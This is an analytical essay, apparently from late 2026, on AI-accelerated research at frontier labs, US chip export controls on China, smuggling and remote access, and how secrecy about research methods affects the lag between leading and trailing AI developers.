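*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model.

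At the labour stage, a leader pulls ahead if it keeps its best model private or can afford to run many more copies of it. A model it sells gives it much less advantage, because followers can pay to use the same one. A follower shut out of closed models can still run an open-weight model that is some months behind.

At the effort stage, somebody has to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this equation from a Redwood Research essay:

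**speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45**

L is research labour and K is the compute available for research. Ten times the labour with the same compute speeds up progress 3.5-fold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute would need 6.6 times the leader's labour to keep pace, but it has fewer chips to run that labour on. Some economists expect a stricter limit, where extra AI researchers add almost nothing once experiments become the bottleneck. In that case, AI researchers would barely widen the gap between developers, and its size would still depend on the difference in compute.

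At the last stage, research effort turns into better models. The easiest improvements run out first, which slows the leader, while followers can still copy what the leader has found. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI warn that the debate about how strong the whole loop is relies on unreliable data, and they recommend experiments to improve that data.

### What a speed-up does to a seven-month lag

Suppose a follower is seven months behind and both developers progress at the same speed. The leader then starts using AI agents that make its research 1.5 times as fast. If one step is the progress that either developer used to make in a month, the leader now takes 1.5 steps a month and the follower takes one. After t months

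**gap = 7 + 0.5t steps**

After a year the gap is 13 steps, and the follower would need 13 months to reach the leader's present level. Published estimates would show a smaller change, because nearly all of them measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. That lag stays at seven months for the first seven months, while the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up, and rises to 8.7 months after a year.

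If the follower gets the same tools d months after the leader, both then take 1.5 steps a month and the gap stops growing. The lag settles at

**lag = (7 + 0.5d) / 1.5 months**

| When the follower gets the tools | Final gap | Final lag |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 7 steps | 4.7 months |
| 3.5 months later | 8.8 steps | 5.8 months |
| 7 months later | 10.5 steps | 7.0 months |
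| 12 months later | 13 steps | 8.7 months |
| Never | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A follower that gets no help could build the tools itself once its own model is good enough, which in this example happens seven months after the leader builds them. Its research then speeds up as the leader's did, so it stays seven months behind, but its model is 10.5 steps behind in capability instead of seven. If the follower can rent the tools sooner, its lag shrinks. A delay of 3.5 months is about as long as the time between Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

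The lag keeps growing only if the follower gets a smaller speed-up than the leader did from an equally good model, which a shortage of compute could cause. If the follower got the tools after six months but could run only enough agents to work 1.2 times as fast, the gap would reach 11.8 steps after a year and keep growing by 0.3 steps a month.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, gave the first detailed figures from inside a leading company on AI's role in AI development. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of this work to AI but has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor on its own. According to the Free Press Journal, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code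 per quarter as in 2021–2025. Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 12 hours, while the best model two years earlier could complete tasks of up to four minutes.

Epoch AI lists more than sixty kinds of task in AI research and development, and coding is only part of the work, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the extra code implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

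Other estimates from the first half of the year varied a lot. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. METR gave reasons to doubt even these numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It considers it very unlikely that AI was helping them as much as a fourfold speedup on everything would.

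### METR's assessment

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

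METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

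Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, so part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

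Outsiders can check even less of the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version. Those who saw the evidence found much of it open to several interpretations. The public therefore has a rough basis for the twofold figure, but has to trust METR's judgement on the 80% and on the lack of bottlenecks.

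Redaction can hide how much AI speeds up a developer's research, as an earlier disclosure from Anthropic shows. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

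### How much of the speed-up needs chips

Cotra points out that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Better methods account for only part of the growth in effective compute. If the growth of training compute doesn't change, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

**2 + ln(yearly compute growth) / ln(yearly efficiency growth)**

With compute growing 5-fold a year, this comes to 2.7 if efficiency had been growing 10-fold a year and 3.5 if it had been growing 3-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4- to 9-fold. Her rough estimate for today is 10-fold, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

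This calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic scaled up its research compute in proportion, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but experiments require additional compute. Anthropic had more chips to give its researchers, since its total compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025.

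Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, because labour accelerated while compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right, that argument is much weaker, and a follower that rents the same model but has few chips would get a much smaller speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would help settle their disagreement.

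Anthropic's acceleration hadn't produced a visible lead over OpenAI by September, when their best public models were about level. OpenAI also uses its own models for research, so both companies may have sped up. Developers that are behind are getting better tools too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast gains in public models, which these developers can often use.

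### Tests of research skill

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure how well models choose experiments. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same rules, and models are compared with the best human attempt.

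The main measure is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. For Opus 5.5, this ratio was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, a model seven months newer would get about five times as much out of each hour of experiments, though the uncertainty in the trend allows anything from 2.6 to 17 times.

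This would give a developer with a private model a large advantage in speed, but a smaller one in results. Models' final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so seven months of progress raises them by a factor of about 1.4. And anyone who can rent Opus 5.5 gets its full research ability without training it.

The tasks are also easier to check than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the test may be too small to produce inventions.

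*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the choice of which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't. It asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

Many evaluations over the past year have found that agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that these evaluations cover only narrow tasks. It bases the claim in its title on two case studies, which it presents as early evidence.

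Two case studies are limited evidence, but together with TasteVal they suggest that current agents are better at tuning and combining known methods than at open-ended research. Followers do a lot of tuning and combining when they adapt a published method to their own models. Agents may therefore speed up copying more than invention, which would help followers catch up, though TasteVal didn't test that.

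### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, builds on METR's estimate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of their scenario. They now all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

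The forecast depends heavily on one assessment of one company, and most of the best evidence is secret. It also assumes that the acceleration continues. Davidson, too, expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to, but he thinks the loop may not sustain itself after that, because compute may become the bottleneck. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. In the example above, if the leader sped up threefold and the follower did the same seven months later, the lag would still be seven months, but the leader's model would be 21 steps ahead instead of seven.

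## Export controls on chips

The United States tries to keep Chinese AI developers behind mainly by limiting the chips they can get. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence, which it can refuse, to sell certain chips, memory and chipmaking machines to Chinese customers. If AI agents let a developer turn chips into research, a chip shortage does more damage than it did when the controls began in 2022. The rules have almost certainly reduced the number of good chips in China, but it is much less clear how many months they have added to the American lead.

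### From a rule to a weaker model

BIS rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS restricts HBM so that Chinese companies can't buy it for chips of their own design. It restricts chipmaking machines for the same reason. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print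 the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

Much of this equipment comes from outside America, so BIS also requires licences for many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

A ban doesn't take away the chips a developer already has. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which BIS blocked in October 2023, and released the model 14 months later. What a ban does is slow the growth of the developer's chip stock. Suppose the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year and both sides' methods improve 3-fold. If the follower's compute grows only f-fold a year, then after t years

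**added lag = t × ln(5 / f) / ln 15 years**

| Follower's yearly compute growth | Added lag after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| no growth | 7 months | 14 months | 29 months |

The effect of a mild control would take years to stand out from the noise in lag estimates. Even a severe control's effect wouldn't show until the follower had trained and released its next models.

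### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. The analyst Gregory Allen notes that Nvidia developed the H800, a degraded version of the H100, to comply with these rules. A year later, BIS blocked the H800 by dropping the interconnect test, so that processing power alone could trigger the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, making it poor for training models but good for serving them. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking machines.

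In its last week, the Biden administration went further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up worldwide licensing of advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

The Trump administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's chip sales to China twice in 2025. It stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December it announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in processing power and has more and faster memory. No American government had approved such a powerful AI chip for China before, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations.

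Few H200s reached China at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet on 14 July 2026 he told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). China was also holding back imports. It let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The American licences reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Together, the two allowances equal about a sixth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

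### What is in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced this policy in January, replacing a presumption of denial that still applies to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that the sale won't divert factory capacity from them, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

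A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main terms:

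- A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, under 1% of the cluster Meta built in 2024.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
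- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

The same rule formally repealed most of the Biden framework. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a licence requirement dating from 2023 also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

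Another control extends restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. That date has just passed, so the control is in force again unless the bureau has extended the suspension.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have often stocked up on chips before a ban. In August 2023, the press reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of chips, including about 100,000 A800s, another chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the rules. BIS blocked further sales of the A800 that October. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips in total at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. These totals understate the difference in computing power because they count all chips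 equally, and it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the largest smuggling estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, or somewhat fewer if most of the chips are older. By comparison, Anthropic had 1.2 million at the end of 2025, though the smuggled chips are presumably spread among many owners.

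Part of the evidence is public. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Ordinary servers are legal and fall under the same customs code, but they cost far less than the average of $350,000 to $450,000 in the Indonesian and Malaysian data. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If all of it were eight-chip AI servers at $400,000 each, that would be about 220,000 chips. The rest of the estimate relies on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

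Prosecutions indicate that smuggling happens on a large scale. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $50,000 per chip, that would be about 50,000 chips.

Renting restricted chips was simpler than buying them, because US law covered their sale but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report. The total number of rented chips is hard to estimate. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping these rentals only in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. The licensed H200s give a partial figure, since more than half of the 200,000 allowed to ByteDance and Tencent must be kept outside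 mainland China.

The November rule is already having an effect. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre owners who signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues point out a remaining gap in the controls: a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad.

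### Chips made in China

According to Anthropic's paper, Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match those in McGuire's study. TrendForce's summary of the study lists its assumptions, which McGuire considers highly optimistic for Huawei.

| Year | Huawei AI chips assumed | Share of Nvidia's total computing power |
|---|---|---|
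| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia makes more chips every year and improves them faster. The 2027 figure relies on both companies' product plans, which often slip. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he is defending a policy that his former colleagues made. But Epoch AI also puts Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's, and expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

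The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argues against selling advanced chips to China, gives a lower estimate. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who served in both Trump administrations, cited it to Congress in June. The estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and all American production, including chips from Google and Amazon, at 6.89 million. If a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s, Huawei's output for the year is 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. Even the higher figure is less than a third of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

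The main obstacle for Chinese chips is quantity, not price. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's 910B had a third of the H100's performance at a third of the price. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main bottleneck. These estimates leave out some domestic supply because Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, but other Chinese designers also depend on scarce memory and DUV production lines.

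### How large a lead the controls could produce

Each estimate of the American advantage can be converted into a time lag by assuming that the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and that the follower gains nothing from other sources.

| Estimate | American advantage | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 production, unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2–6.7× | 1–8 months |
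| CSIS, number of chips at the end of 2025 | 3.1× | 5 months |
| Study cited by Anthropic, with tighter controls | about 11× | 11 months |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 production, no exports or smuggling | 21–49× | 13–17 months |
| McGuire, Huawei against Nvidia, 2026 | 25× | 14 months |
| McGuire, Huawei against Nvidia, 2027 | 50× | 17 months |

These are national or company-wide totals, but a lag depends on the chips that individual developers have. If a government gave most of its chips to one company, the country's lag would be smaller than the table implies. Production in a single year also differs from the total stock of chips.

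The elevenfold figure is the advantage America would have if it tightened its controls, not the one it has now. Anthropic doesn't name the figure's source. It argues that tighter controls and an end to distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". By the same formula, a 12-month lead requires 15 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 225 times. An elevenfold advantage gives about 11 months. An effective block on distillation might add two to five more, so the low end of Anthropic's range is plausible. The high end would need something else, such as AI research agents that benefit the leader much more than the follower. Anthropic expects this because it thinks developers with more compute will also discover better methods sooner.

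The table also shows why the H200 decision was contentious. Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same memory, and that the lost B200 production would have 1.7 times the performance of the exported H200s. This assumes that memory makers can't increase supply at all. The certification BIS requires mentions factory capacity for chips but not memory, so an exporter might satisfy it and still cause this delay.

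### Evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese executives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic's paper reports that top Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

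These executives have reasons to complain about a chip shortage, since it gives them an excuse for weaker models and helps them ask Beijing for money or import permits. But admitting the shortage also puts off investors and contradicts Chinese officials' message that the controls are futile. Training their main models in Malaysia also fits what they say, because their companies wouldn't need to do that if they could get all the chips they wanted at home.

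Limited capital can also cause a shortage of chips. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, are held back by both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, roughly 4.5 times as much. That difference alone would predict a lag of nearly seven months, about the average that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. The comparison is rough, and Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better chips, but it shows that money could account for much of the gap.

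### Why the lag has stayed at months

Four years after the first controls, the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by months. If the controls had held Chinese compute growth to 2-fold a year since October 2022, the lag should have grown by about 16 months. No estimate shows an increase close to that. Either Chinese developers' compute has grown nearly as fast as American developers', as Epoch AI tentatively thinks, or they have compensated with better methods and distillation.

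Leaks and loose rules partly explain why export controls haven't slowed Chinese developers more. Nvidia legally sold the H800 in China for several months in 2023 and the H20 for longer, and developers gained access to many better chips through smuggling and rentals. Because they have never faced strict controls for long, the results so far are weak evidence about what such controls would do.

Critics have a different explanation, which economists call induced innovation. John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, firms invent ways to use less of it. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) lists this as one of three weaknesses of export controls, along with China's own chipmaking and resentment among other countries over tiered access. It also questions whether AI is a race with a finish line, citing Jeffrey Ding's argument that a country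 gains more from putting a technology to work across its economy than from developing it first. This objection is to the goal of the controls, and it could be right even if they lengthen the lag.

DeepSeek's attention methods look like a real case of innovation induced by scarcity. They cut the cost of serving models, which is where Chinese developers are furthest behind in compute. But controls backfire only if the extra inventions are worth more than the lost chips. If a control halves a developer's compute, the developer has to double its efficiency to get back to where it was, and American companies can adopt whatever it publishes. Anthropic adds that inventing methods also takes chips, though by Barnett's count many useful methods needed few. Scarcity probably makes Chinese developers more efficient, but there is no good evidence that the gains have made up for all the missing compute.

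### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since 2025 that the controls failed because they gave Huawei a protected home market. In his view, if Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips, they would keep writing software for them, and Huawei would have fewer customers and less money for research. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, since it earned $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

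Huang's recent testimony has damaged his credibility on chip smuggling. He used to say confidently that China wasn't getting smuggled Nvidia chips. When lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, he mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He told them it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had not broken US law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). Two days later, senators from both parties pressed him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This testimony doesn't settle whether he is right about Huawei.

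China was building its own chip industry well before the export controls. It launched a national chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, and the Institute for Progress expects it to keep building the industry whatever the United States does. China has also restricted its own companies' purchases of Nvidia chips, so US permission to sell doesn't guarantee sales. Huawei's output depends more on its supply of memory and chipmaking equipment than on demand, so extra customers can't increase it while those are scarce. Controls on chips therefore work better alongside controls on chipmaking equipment. A ban on Nvidia's chips alone would give Huawei more customers and let it buy the equipment to supply them.

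Huang's case is stronger over a longer period. A guaranteed market gives Chinese companies a reason to write software for Huawei's chips and to invest in Chinese memory and lithography, which could pay off in the 2030s. The Institute for Progress accepts that limited sales could in theory slow Huawei down, but thinks they would mean giving up America's main advantage in compute. The choice therefore depends partly on when the most important AI systems arrive. If they arrive by about 2028, as Anthropic expects, that favours using the advantage now.

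Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has campaigned for tighter controls since at least January 2025, when he argued that DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed. He says that powerful AI could help an authoritarian government repress its people and gain a military advantage, and that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety work. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the controls, because Chinese developers compete with it and the chips they can't buy are easier for Anthropic to get.

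### The lag without controls

The same formula gives a rough idea of how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. If the current lag is six months and the controls have left the best Chinese developers with two-thirds of the compute they would otherwise have, the lag without the controls would be about four months. It would be about three months if the controls have halved that compute, and about zero if they have cut it to a quarter.

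Nobody can observe which of these is right. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first controls, so there is almost no record of the race before them, and there is no version of China without controls to compare. Without the controls, Alibaba might have bought several times as many chips, or it might have lacked the money. American companies would have had fewer chips, since Nvidia couldn't have supplied everyone. With more chips, Chinese developers might also have distilled less and published fewer ways to save compute. Two or three months seems a reasonable guess for the effect of the controls, but zero and six are both possible.

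The November rule is a better test than any earlier rule because it could take away compute that Chinese developers are using today. The first big models they train entirely after the February deadline will probably appear in mid-2027 or later. If the rule halves a developer's compute, that developer's lag should grow by about three months, which would be hard to see in one release but should show up over several. Because safeguards against distillation tightened at the same time, analysts will also need to know how many chips these developers lost.

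## Publishing and keeping research secret

Export controls limit a trailing developer's access to chips, but they have little effect on the spread of methods. American export law largely exempts published information, so the developer that discovers a method usually decides who else can read about it.

Developers decide separately whether to publish each kind of information. Competitors can learn what to try from a paper on a method. Training details show them how large a model to train, what mix of data to use and how much compute to use. A list of failed experiments would spare them the same failures, though companies rarely publish one. Evaluation evidence, including test scores, staff surveys and incident records, helps outsiders judge how capable and how dangerous a model is. Safety findings show other developers how to make their own models behave better, or which training practices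 to avoid.

### How the field became secretive

In the 2010s, companies published much of their AI research. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Allowing this was in the companies' own interest, because publishing builds a researcher's reputation, and a company that forbade it would have found it harder to hire the best people. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

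In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released them in stages over the next nine months. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. The students published their version in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model.

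OpenAI described GPT-2's design in a paper but kept GPT-4's design secret when it announced the model in March 2023. In the technical report, it left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making them harder to get approved. One researcher there told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine Google DeepMind publishing the transformer paper today.

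### What developers disclose in 2026

The leading American developers now publish much more about what their models can do than about how they built them. They release system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Anthropic leaves out some information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Researchers at AI companies read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn how competitors handle safety problems such as monitoring, but these documents usually lack the detail that would make them most useful, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

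DeepSeek's reports on its V4 models give the architecture, the number of training tokens, the stages of post-training and even two fixes that the company can't fully explain. DeepSeek is less open about data, and hasn't released the text on which it trained V3 or R1. Chinese developers have also tended to publish less about safety. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) failing grades in its summer 2025 safety index, which rewards disclosure. Companies also change their minds about openness. Epoch AI notes that Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving the other way.

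### Bostrom on openness and racing

Bostrom argued that openness speeds up AI development in the short run, because more people can use what already exists. Over a longer period, a rule that made everyone publish could reduce investment, since a company earns less from an idea that its competitors can use for free. But copying takes time, so the inventor still gets a brief advantage, and researchers who know about each other's work duplicate less of it. Bostrom thought that such a rule could speed up or slow down progress, and that a single company's choice to publish more would probably speed it up a little.

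He worried more about racing. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with close rivals may lose its lead to somebody less careful. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable create the same problem. With more developers near the frontier, it is also more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

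This argument supports secrecy only if the leader then uses its lead to work on safety, and a company that hides its methods for commercial reasons may keep going at full speed. Research done long before dangerous systems exist will have spread by the time they do, whether or not the company published it, so a developer could publish early and stop later with little downside. American developers have more or less done this. But Bostrom pointed out that if a company can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI made openness part of its brand when it started, and it is now one of the more secretive companies.

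### How much lead secrecy buys

Secrecy keeps a method from competitors only until they find it themselves or hear about it. Epoch AI points out that methods spread through gossip and through researchers who change jobs. One developer's success may also convince the others that something is possible and worth a serious effort, a "four minute mile" effect.

Suppose that secrecy makes every improvement in the leader's methods reach followers T months later than publication would. If efficiency grows a-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold, secrecy adds

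**added lag = T × ln a / ln(5a)**

| Delay from secrecy (T) | Added lag if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Added lag if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |

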